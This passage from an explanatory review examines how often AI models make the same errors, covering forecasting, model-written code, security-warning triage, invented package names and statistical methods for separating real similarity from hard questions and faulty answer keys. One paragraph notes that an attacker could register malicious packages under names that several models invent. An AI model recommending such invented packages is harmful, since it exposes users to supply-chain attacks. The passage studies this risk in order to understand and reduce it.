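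Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. A correlation is unaffected by a constant bias like this, but the bias would remain in an average of the three forecasts.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts directly with each other. This kept the shared outcome out of the comparison, but it also counted agreement between forecasts that were both right. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4's differed more.

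They also tested how excluding individual models affected the score of a team that averaged five forecasts, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. This suggests that Grok 4's errors differed from the others' in a way that improved the average, but 113 questions are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely.

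### Program code

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each output, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two studies from 2026 examine whether the same is true of programs written by language models.

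Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, but not the largest models of 2026. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, for a total of 900 solutions per problem. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of solutions that failed at least one of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, which left 19% with partial failures to compare.

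Suppose two programs take the same ten tests, and one fails three while the other fails four. If the failures were independent, they would overlap on 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 tests on average. If they overlap on three, Nogueira and colleagues score the pair 2.4, because the overlap is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected value.

Pairs of solutions scored 2.04 on average. On the average problem, 65.9% of pairs overlapped by a statistically significant margin. Pairs by the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs by different models, so using a different model reduced the overlap only a little on average. Which models were paired mattered more. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 as a pair, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40.

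These scores are hard to interpret on their own because they grow with the number of tests. Each score is the ordinary error correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same ones score 3, so an average of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 or higher.

The larger number of tests also explains most, and possibly all, of the rise in the average score to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. There were about 21 edge-case tests per problem, enough for complete overlap to score about 4.4. This weakens Nogueira and colleagues' conclusion that failures align more on difficult inputs.

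Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so the researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. On one problem, the test results made 34 programs look more different than they were. The programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall figures, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

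On average, 88% of single solutions were fully correct, compared with 91% of five-program votes. That gain is 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model worked inside a coding agent, software that lets it use tools and revise its own work. The agents tried to write the interceptor program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Each passing program then ran on a million random inputs.

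Most of the programs were highly reliable, and 27 never failed, including every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex agent. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The programs that failed at least once formed 158 pairs in which the two programs came from different agents. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In another 50, their failures were not positively correlated.

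Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, so this mistake probably explains nearly all of the 429 shared failures. This is unusually clear evidence of the same error in separately written work, but it comes from a single specification.

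### Agents and open-ended answers

In *Taxi* (2026), four agents judged whether each of 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws was real or a false alarm. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, and because there were only two possible verdicts, they gave the same wrong answer on each. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about 120.

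Nearly half of those 574 warnings came from a single software project. Without it, all four agents were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected. The ratio is still 4.8, so the excess does not depend on that project.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) seems to show less agreement. Four of its twelve models each solved 43 of 61 programming tasks. Excluding tasks that none of the twelve models solved, the median overlap between two of these four models' failures was 20% (range 12.5% to 50%).

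A low percentage overlap can still be above chance. All twelve models failed the same nine tasks. Each of the four tied models also failed nine of the other 52 tasks, and two independent models would share between one and two of those failures on average. An overlap of 20% means that they shared three. Including the nine tasks that no model solved, the median pair shared 12 failures, compared with about five under independence. These small counts don't show that the models fail independently, but they do show that two models with the same score can each solve several tasks that the other cannot.

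Matching wrong answers are more striking when questions are open-ended, because there is no short list of wrong options. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Their answers often told users to install packages, which are ready-made software from public registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references were to packages that did not exist.

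The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered a malicious package under one of these names could reach users of all five. On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either invented. The highest share was 34%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

Names invented at random would almost never match like this, but package naming conventions make some wrong guesses natural. Of the 104 names, 54 were one character away from a real package's name. Four others referred to real parts of the Ember web framework that developers cannot install separately. Churilov also compared each model's full list of invented names, so two models could match by inventing the same name for different questions.

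## How much of the agreement comes from hard questions, tempting options and faulty answer keys?

Two models with nothing in common can still share many more wrong answers than chance predicts, because some questions are hard for almost every model, some wrong options attract almost every model that errs, and some answer keys are wrong. The usual estimates of chance agreement don't account for these causes, so the shared errors can be mistaken for similarity between the models.

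Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Two models get every easy question right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard one right. Both score about 80%. They will miss about 10 of the same questions, whereas the usual calculation, which multiplies their overall error rates (0.2 × 0.2), predicts 4. Their error consistency is about 0.38 instead of zero, even though one model failing a hard question doesn't make the other more likely to fail it.

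Difficulty affects how often models err, but not which wrong option they choose. If two models picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree one third of the time when both were wrong, however hard the question was. Kim and colleagues measured an agreement rate of 0.60 on HELM, so something besides difficulty must lead models to choose the same wrong answers.

Tempting wrong options could explain the agreement. Suppose one option drew three quarters of the wrong answers to every four-option question, and the rest were split evenly. Two models that erred independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong. With ten options, if one drew 64% of the wrong answers, the match rate would be 43%, about the same as the Hugging Face average. Test writers often include such options on purpose, to catch people with a particular misunderstanding.

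A faulty answer key can make models appear to share errors when they are right. If the right answer is C but the key lists B, any two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong for choosing C, and the benchmark will count this as the same mistake.

When someone uses one model to check another and both choose the same tempting wrong option, the check misses the error, whatever made the option tempting. If the answer key is wrong instead, only the measurement suffers, because both models gave the user the right answer.

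### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo and colleagues tested how much of the published excess agreement disappears once the null model accounts for question difficulty. Two of them, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan, were re-examining ideas they had helped to establish. Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that defined algorithmic monoculture.

Their null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its one-dimensional form, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

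P(right) = Φ(a_i × θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty parameter. Despite the name, a higher d_i means an easier question. The slope a_i sets how much ability matters on that question. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. If the slope is 1, a model with ability 1 has a 98% chance of correctly answering a question with d_i = 1 and a 50% chance on one with d_i = −1.

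Given these numbers, the null model treats every result as independent of the others. Jo and colleagues score each result as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then subtract the predicted chance of success to get a residual. They then subtract each model's average residual and correlate what remains for every pair of models. Failing a question with a 90% chance of success gives a residual of −0.9, while failing one with a 10% chance gives −0.1. Joint failures on hard questions therefore add much less to the correlation than joint failures on easy ones.

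They applied this to 72 HELM models and 451 Hugging Face models, slightly different selections from the same two leaderboards. To record which wrong answer each model chose, they treated every answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. If the key lists A and a model picks B, the model fails items A and B and passes items C and D. The difficulty parameter for item B then reflects how tempting B is, so this null model accounts for tempting options as well as hard questions. The results changed little when they used one item per question.

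Jo and colleagues compared four null models: Kim and colleagues' model, the one behind Goel and colleagues' CAPA, an item response model with the same difficulty for every item, and the full item response model. The first three left widespread positive correlations. The full model shrank them substantially, and the correlations for some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

At face value, this suggests that most of the excess agreement came from the questions. Jo and colleagues think their null model may instead have wrongly removed the effect they were looking for.

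### When shared failures look like difficulty

Nobody had an independent measure of question difficulty. Jo and colleagues estimated it from the same answers whose agreement they wanted to explain, so a question that every model missed counted as very hard, even if the models missed it because of a shared misconception.

Models A and B from the earlier example show how large this effect can be. They are both right on 72 of 100 questions, both wrong on 12, and split on 16. Suppose we fit a simple item response model, with a difficulty for each question but no slopes, to these two models alone. They have the same score, so they get the same estimated ability. The best-fitting chance of success is 1 on the questions both got right, 0 on those both got wrong, and 0.5 on the rest. The residuals are zero except on the 16 split questions, where one model has +0.5 and the other −0.5. The residual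 correlation is therefore −1, although the pair's error consistency was 0.50. It would still be −1 if both models were wrong on 19 questions and split on only two.

The effect is weaker in larger pools but doesn't go away. Fitting a difficulty for each question makes the models' residuals on that question sum to roughly zero. If the residuals vary about equally for all models, the average correlation across pairs must be close to −1/(m − 1), where m is the number of models. For 72 models that is −0.014. An average near zero is therefore almost guaranteed under this null model, so it isn't evidence that the models err independently. Comparing the pairs is more informative, because it shows whether some have correlations well above the others.

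Jo and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a second experiment using real models. They first fitted the full null model to OpenAI's HELM models alone. The residual correlations looked like noise, even though these models probably share designs and training data. As Jo and colleagues added other companies' models to the pool, positive correlations appeared among the OpenAI models. These appeared without any change in the OpenAI models' answers, because the new models shifted the difficulty estimates by getting some of the "impossible" questions right and some of the "trivial" ones wrong.

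Jo and colleagues found the same pattern in a setting where they controlled how alike the models were. They trained 57 small models to predict from census-type data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were logistic regressions and small neural networks. The forests looked unrelated when analyzed alone. Their similarity emerged as the researchers added the other types to the pool, and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded at random.

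One reason, according to a further theorem, is that many different sets of abilities and difficulties fit the data almost equally well when the models or questions in a pool vary little in some respect. The theorem bounds how much these sets can differ by a quantity proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how much the pool varies in the respect where it varies least, so cutting h to a quarter doubles the bound. Similarity is therefore harder to measure when the models in the pool are alike.

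A null model could include more than difficulty. Some language models may be better at mathematics and others at law, for example, which would also make certain pairs fail together. Item response theory can account for this by giving each language model several abilities instead of one. Jo and colleagues prove that there is no natural point at which to stop adding such factors, because a rich enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement.

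A null model that includes a hidden type for each question can account for all the correlation between models' results. With two models, every question belongs to one of four types: both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so no correlation is left over. The same proof works for m models, with at most 2^m types. A companion result shows that as a series of null models comes closer to fitting the data perfectly, the leftover correlation between every pair of models shrinks to zero. Jo and colleagues saw this happen on both leaderboards when they raised the number of abilities per model from 1 to 64.

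So no calculation can settle which common causes to subtract. For example, five models all gave the superseded answer about the plastics regulation. An item response model fitted to those five would class the question as very hard, but a researcher studying whether models inherit the same outdated text would count the result as the shared failure they were looking for. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model on reasoned grounds before looking at the data, repeating the analysis under several reasonable null models, and investigating any differences in the results.

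Estimating difficulty without using the models being compared would avoid some of the circularity. If people found a question easy but all the models missed it, ordinary difficulty would be a poor explanation. But as Jo and colleagues point out, researchers would have to decide which people to use as the baseline.

Jo and colleagues followed their own advice by giving each model two ability scores and plotting the results. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely tracked accuracy. The researchers could not tell whether the models were independent once difficulty was accounted for or the pool was too uniform to reveal what its models share, because the result fits both explanations equally well.

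The results were clearer on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters lined up better with the models' origins, such as a common contributor, family or development process, than with differences in skill. Subtracting the second ability would have been fair if one cluster had been good at mathematics and the other at reading, but scores by question type did not support that. Subtracting it here would therefore remove the effect of shared origins, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some real monoculture exists on this leaderboard.

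That is good evidence that related models share errors beyond what difficulty explains. It is much weaker evidence about models from separate developers, because many models on the Hugging Face list are adaptations of other people's models, and these alone could produce the clusters.

### How much do tempting options explain?

Models can strongly favor one wrong option even when there is no good reason to prefer it. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) removed the passages from nine reading-test questions and put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Random guessing would have spread its answers across the options.

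Bradley then removed the questions as well and asked GPT-4o to pick from the bare list of options. It still chose some options much more often than others. Its most common choice was sometimes the same as with the question present and sometimes different. An option's wording can therefore be part of why a model picks it. Bradley also tried one of the questions on seven models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and took the results as a hint that different models favor the same options.

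Tieman and Markou built an allowance for such favorites into the chance level for their score, which divides matching wrong answers by cases with at least one wrong. The score they expect from independent models is

expected score = p1 × p2 / (p1 + p2 − p1 × p2) × h

where p1 and p2 are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The last term, h, is the chance that two wrong answers match, and Tieman and Markou estimate it from the other 36 models in the study.

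For each question, they collect the other models' wrong answers and calculate the chance that two drawn at random are the same. If eight of ten wrong answers are B and two are C, the chance is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 0.64. They get the expected agreement by averaging this chance over the questions on which each model in the pair gave at least one wrong answer. The corrected score is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), the same rescaling as in CAPA and error consistency.

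This baseline is much better than 1/(k − 1), which assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, so its wrong answers are meant to be tempting. On eight of the ten, the expected score was still between about 0.02 and 0.10. The corrected score averaged about 0.14, so matching errors remained well above this baseline.

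However, not all of that remainder is evidence of similarity, because the baseline multiplies the two models' overall error rates as if every question were equally hard.

The two models from the start of the section, which miss half of 40 hard questions and none of 60 easy ones, show what this does. Suppose that half of all wrong answers to a question match, because of tempting options, and that the models have nothing else in common:

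| | Observed | Expected by the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint errors | 10 | 4 |
| Matching wrong answers | 5 | 2 |
| Cases with at least one wrong | 30 | 36 |
| Score | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The corrected score is (0.167 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056), or about 0.12. Difficulty and tempting options alone could therefore produce most of an average like 0.14. Their actual share depends on how unevenly the study's errors were spread over the questions. Real benchmarks nearly always mix easy and hard questions, so some inflation of the score is very likely.

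The 0.14 could be too high as a measure of what particular pairs share, but it could also be too low as a measure of what the whole group shares. Because h comes from the other models' answers, it includes any misconception that all the models share. If all 38 models chose the same wrong option on a question, h would be 1 and every match there would count as expected. Jo and colleagues found the same problem for question difficulty.

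The differences between pairs are more reliable. Every pair faced the same hard questions and tempting options, so these can't easily explain why some pairs match much more than others. Tieman and Markou designed the score to compare pairs, so that they could test whether a measure based on compressing models' writing predicts which pairs err together.

### Faulty keys and the most accurate models

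Bradley also examined the questions that every model got wrong, using published answers from 37 models to MMLU-Pro, the same set of roughly 12,000 questions that the Hugging Face leaderboard uses. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions, or about 1.3%.

These 160 questions had ten options each. Bradley estimates that if the 37 models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them, or eight or nine models. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. On one question all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

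In six of those seven questions, which look like the most dramatic shared mistakes in the data, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley calls this exceptional and says that the key is right in most cases, but reports tracing only these seven. They can't be taken as typical of the 160, because near-unanimity is expected when capable models all choose the right answer and the key doesn't list it. A faulty key is a less plausible explanation where the models' wrong answers were scattered.

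Faulty keys distort comparisons between strong and weak models in a particular way. Imagine a test of 1,000 four-option questions, 40 of which have the wrong answer in the key. Each pair of models below makes its real mistakes independently and picks wrong options at random, so neither pair shares any tendency to err:

| True accuracy of both models | Accuracy by the key | Joint errors by the key | Same "wrong" answer | Agreement when both wrong |
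|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 58% | 184 | 67 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 77% | 73 | 39 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 91% | 41 | 37 | 0.90 |

The chance level is 0.33 throughout. The weakest pair's agreement is barely above it, because the pair's real mistakes far outnumber the 40 faulty questions. The strongest pair makes only two or three real joint errors, so nearly all its recorded joint errors are faulty questions that both models answered correctly. These questions account for 36 of the pair's 37 matching answers that the benchmark marks wrong.

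This imaginary test reproduces one of the best-known findings about error agreement, that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both reported it from benchmarks with ordinary, imperfect answer keys. Their finding therefore needs checking on questions with verified answers, though the example doesn't show that it is an artifact. The check matters more with each new generation of models, because real mistakes become rarer while the faulty questions stay in the test.

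Faulty keys are a much weaker explanation for the high average agreement on the leaderboards. In Bradley's MMLU-Pro data, the median pair of models had about 4,600 joint errors. If 4% of the keys (about 480 questions) were wrong and such a pair gave matching answers on all of them, its agreement when both models were wrong would rise by about 0.09. Kim and colleagues found an average excess of nearly 0.30 on the same benchmark, so faulty keys would leave most of it unexplained.

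### An audit that removed the shared failures

Chen's study of 67 models from 21 providers gives the clearest case of grading faults that look like shared mistakes. In its June 2026 results, every model failed the same 17 MATH-500 problems, far more than pairwise correlations had predicted.

In September, Chen's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), withdrew the result. An audit had traced all 17 failures to evaluation errors. One came from a truncated answer, and the other 16 were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. The program therefore marked correct answers wrong for every model.

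The audit covered the other tests too:

| Test | Missed by every model, June | Missed by every model, September |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, free text | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Some of the programming problems accept several correct outputs, and once Chen used checkers that allowed for this, there was no programming problem that every model failed. There was also no such problem in AIME, a mathematics competition. The one remaining question that every model got wrong is from MMLU-Pro, and it is a doubtful case because blinded raters judged it ambiguous.

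Most of the ten free-text science questions that every model missed could not be answered without the options that Chen had removed. Chen then screened out such questions, using a rule fixed before collecting new data, which left 54. When a majority of the five judges decided whether an answer was correct, at least one model got each of the 54 right. When all five judges had to agree that an answer was correct, there were still four questions that every model missed.

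The June results suggested that models fail together when they write their own answers but not when they choose from a list. This difference disappeared after the audit, when the majority-vote counts were zero in both formats.

The grading errors went well beyond the questions that every model missed. The best score on the 330 MATH-500 problems rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, so the June grading must have marked at least 50 of the current top model's correct answers as wrong. The June correlations between models' errors are also unreliable because they were based on the same grades.

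The evidence that all of today's models often fail together no longer stands. This does not affect Chen's proof that pairwise figures cannot determine how often every model in a pool is wrong on the same question. Faulty grades and real shared blind spots look the same in the statistics, and Chen now says that only reading the questions can tell them apart.

The corrected rates of zero are still uncertain. When no problem out of 330 defeats every model, the true all-wrong rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, and with 54 problems it could be nearly 7%. A problem also stays off the all-wrong list if just one of 67 models solves it. Two models could share dozens of mistakes while a third got all of those questions right, so an all-wrong rate of zero offers little reassurance to someone who relies on just two.

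*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) also reports grading faults of this kind, in Omni-MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems. It describes a cleaned version of the benchmark, with edits to 14.6% of the problems, and compares the original automatic grader, Omni-Judge, with a second judge. Where the two disagreed, experts found Omni-Judge wrong 96.4% of the time. If a grader consistently rejects a particular correct answer, every model that gives that answer will appear to make the same mistake.

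Other unanimous failures need to be checked in the same way before they count as shared mistakes. They include the 107 medical questions that twelve models all missed and the HELM question about candidates' signatures that all 71 models missed. Some evidence from outside multiple-choice tests is less vulnerable to faulty answer keys. A software package that a model invents is missing from the registry whatever an answer key lists, and most of the joint failures in the missile-interceptor programs were traced to a specific mistake in geometry. These errors are real, though difficulty or a tempting wrong answer may have contributed to them.

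## Which predicts agreement best: architecture, developer or accuracy?

Among the models on HELM, which come mainly from large companies, accuracy is by far the best predictor of agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where many models are adapted from other people's, a shared architecture label predicts agreement slightly better than accuracy does. A shared developer is the weakest predictor in both groups. These rankings come mostly from one regression by Kim and colleagues, and they depend on which models the researchers compared and how much those models differed in accuracy.

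### How the regression works

Kim and colleagues used a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others, to predict how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For each pair of models, they recorded this rate, the two models' accuracies and whether they came from the same company. For the Hugging Face models, they also had architecture labels and sizes. The fitting procedure finds the coefficients that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the observed rates.

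Without its minor terms, the Hugging Face formula is

predicted agreement = 0.398 + 0.076 × (same architecture) + 0.066 × (same company) + 0.014 × z1 + 0.013 × z2 + 0.023 × z1 × z2 − 0.022 × (size gap)

"Same architecture" and "same company" equal 1 if the two models match and 0 if they don't. The z values are the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The Hugging Face models average roughly 47% with a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so a model with 53% accuracy has a z of about 1. The size gap is also measured in standard deviations.

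Each coefficient gives the change in predicted agreement when one feature changes and the others stay the same. Two average models with different labels and from different companies have a predicted agreement of 0.398. This rises to 0.474 if they share a label, and to 0.540 if they also come from the same company.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
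| Same architecture label | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| First model's accuracy | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model's accuracy | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Size gap | −0.022 | no data | no data |
| Number of pairs | 60,726 | 2,485 | 190 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

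In the résumé column, the predicted quantity is the correlation between two models' residuals, and "accuracy" is the correlation between a model's ratings and the human ratings.

Kim and colleagues put the two models of each pair in random order, so the two accuracy coefficients measure the same thing and should be nearly equal. They are nearly equal for both leaderboards, but for résumés they are 0.015 and 0.028, which shows how imprecise an estimate from 20 models can be. The résumé coefficient for a shared company is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.046.

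Model size has little effect on predicted agreement once the formula accounts for accuracy. A model one standard deviation larger than average adds only about 0.001. The difference in size between two models matters more, since models of similar size agree more often, but changing that difference by one standard deviation still has less than a third of the effect of a shared label.

The full regression also has two terms, one for each model in a pair, indicating whether that model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Neither term differs clearly from zero, but this doesn't settle whether the design affects errors, because the regression has no term for whether both models use it.

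### How much accuracy adds

Accuracy appears in three terms, so its effect depends on how accurate both models are. For two Hugging Face models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, these terms add 0.014 + 0.013 + 0.023 = 0.050 to the predicted agreement. That is less than the 0.076 for a shared architecture label or the 0.066 for a shared company.

On HELM, the same step adds about 0.136, around six times the effect of a shared company. For two average HELM models, sharing a company raises predicted agreement about as much as making each model 2 percentage points more accurate.

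In the Hugging Face data, the ranking reverses for the most accurate models, and accuracy has a larger effect on agreement than a shared architecture label. When both models are two standard deviations above average accuracy, the product term is multiplied by four, and accuracy adds about 0.145 to predicted agreement. This is nearly twice the effect of a shared label and slightly more than the combined effect of a shared label and a shared company. The effects of accuracy and a shared label are equal when both models are about 1.3 standard deviations above average.

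Only six of the 349 Hugging Face models have a listed accuracy of 60% or more, which is about two standard deviations above average. The top four score between 70% and 73%. All four have the Qwen2 label and a listed size of 77.97 billion parameters, and three come from one contributor. They are probably versions of one model, so any agreement among them is poor evidence about whether accuracy predicts agreement. HELM adds no data in this range, because its best model is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the HELM average.

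The next table shows the formulas' predictions for several kinds of model pairs. The models in each pair come from different companies, and the Hugging Face pairs also have different labels and average sizes. The last two columns come from a second set of regressions, in which Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers as a share of all questions that at least one model missed.

| Accuracy of the pair | Hugging Face, both wrong | HELM, both wrong | Hugging Face, at least one wrong | HELM, at least one wrong |
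|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both one SD below average | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| One SD below, one SD above | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both one SD above average | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Both two SDs above average | 0.54 | no such models | 0.33 | no such models |

On HELM, agreement when both models are wrong rises steadily with accuracy, from 0.52 to 0.74. On Hugging Face, by contrast, two fairly weak models agree about as much as two average ones, and predicted agreement is lowest for a weak model paired with a strong one. Much of the apparent effect of high accuracy on Hugging Face may therefore be due to the models having similar accuracy.

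The second measure shows this even more clearly, because the weak pair and the strong pair both score 0.26 on Hugging Face. But the strong pair starts from a lower chance level. If two models with 41% accuracy erred independently, both would be wrong in about 42% of the cases where at least one is wrong. For two models with 53% accuracy, the figure would be about 31%. The strong pair therefore has to exceed chance by more to reach the same score.

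A coefficient also doesn't show how much of the variation between pairs a feature explains. A feature that few pairs share can have a large coefficient and still explain little of that variation. On the published Hugging Face list, about 30% of pairs share an architecture label, but only around 1% appear to share a company.

We can roughly estimate each feature's contribution from the coefficients if we treat the features as unrelated to each other. On Hugging Face, the architecture label accounts for about half of the explained variation, accuracy for about a third and the size gap for most of the rest. On HELM, accuracy accounts for more than 99%. This is the strongest evidence that accuracy is the main predictor on HELM, although the HELM analysis had no architecture variable to compare it with.

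The résumé results can't count as a third, independent confirmation that accuracy predicts agreement, because noise in the human ratings could produce the same trend. In these results, accuracy adds 0.086 to the correlation between two models that are each one standard deviation above average. As the earlier example showed, noise in the human ratings can give two unrelated models a residual correlation of 0.5 when their own errors have the same variance as the human's. If the models' errors have only a quarter of that variance, the correlation is 0.8. More accurate models would therefore show higher correlations even if they shared no mistakes.

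### What the labels leave out

The 0.076 for a shared architecture includes any effect of a shared parent model as well as any effect of network design, because the regression has no separate variable for the parent. About 150 of the 349 models have the Qwen2 label, and many of them are adaptations or blends of the same few Qwen models. Two people who each adapt Qwen2.5-7B produce models with the same label, different developers and nearly the same parameters.

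Labels that separate related models, like those of the two InternLM models, have the opposite effect. For example, several adaptations of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium are labeled Mistral, while others are labeled Phi3. These labels probably make the coefficient smaller than it would be with a correct record of ancestry.

Models that share a label but not their parameters, such as Meta's Llama and 01.AI's Yi, would provide the best evidence about design. If these separately trained models agreed no more than models with different labels, inheritance would be the better explanation. The regression pools them with close relatives, so it can't distinguish the effect of design from that of inheritance. The clusters that Jo and colleagues found on the same leaderboard also followed the models' origins, which fits inheritance at least as well as design.

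Developer labels have similar problems. On Hugging Face, "same company" can also mean the same individual contributor, and a Llama adaptation made outside Meta counts as having a different developer from the original. On HELM, the nearly identical Google and Writer models count as coming from different companies, while the smallest Llama 2 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 count as coming from the same one. It isn't surprising that such a crude label adds only 0.022.

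The regression has no variable for training data. Developers tend to reuse data across their models, and an adapted model builds on what its parent was trained on. If shared data caused the matching errors, its effect would appear under architecture, developer or accuracy, depending on which overlapped with it most. The coefficients can therefore help predict agreement, but they can't show what would happen if a developer changed one feature and kept everything else the same.

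The published margins of error are also too narrow. The 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from just 349 models, so each model appears in 348 pairs. If one model has unusual errors, all 348 of its pairs will look unusual, but a standard regression treats them as 348 separate pieces of evidence.

The architecture effect would remain statistically significant unless a correction made its standard error about 50 times larger. The effect of a shared company on HELM would lose significance if its standard error were 2.5 times larger, and a correction of that size is quite possible with only 71 models.

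Even taken at face value, an R² of 0.34 means that the recorded features, in the form the regression used, leave about two thirds of the variation between Hugging Face pairs unexplained. Someone choosing two models to check each other would do much better to measure their joint errors on a sample of questions than to rely on labels and accuracy scores.

### Accuracy within separate developers

Goel and colleagues tested whether the accuracy trend holds among models from different developers. They sorted their 130 models into five bands by accuracy and, within each band, compared only pairs from different developers. CAPA, their similarity score, rose with accuracy from band to band. Because the models in a band have similar accuracy, the rise can't come from pairs with very different accuracies becoming rarer near the top.

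This makes it harder to attribute the trend to companies' own model families. The models could still share ancestry, since one developer can build on another's model, as NVIDIA did with Llama.

Confidence could also explain why CAPA rises with accuracy, because it can change CAPA on its own. For example, two copies of a model that is 60% accurate on four-option questions have a CAPA of about 0.18 if they always give their top option a probability of 0.6 and split the rest evenly. If they give it 0.9 instead, their CAPA is about 0.70, even though their answers are the same. If more accurate models are also more confident, CAPA will rise with accuracy for that reason alone. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative similarity measures, so confidence is less likely to explain the whole rise.

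Both versions of the accuracy trend should also be discounted for the hard questions and faulty answer keys described earlier. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys in their medical test without seeing any model's answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key. On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong and at least eight chose the same answer. The objection to the key survived the second review on 59 of these. The auditor is also a language model and may share the others' misconceptions, so 59 is not a firm count of faulty keys.

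### Do models from the same family err more alike?

*Hidden Clones* (2026) took a simpler approach and measured error correlations between pairs of 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The average correlation was 0.67 for pairs from the same model family and 0.53 for pairs from different families.

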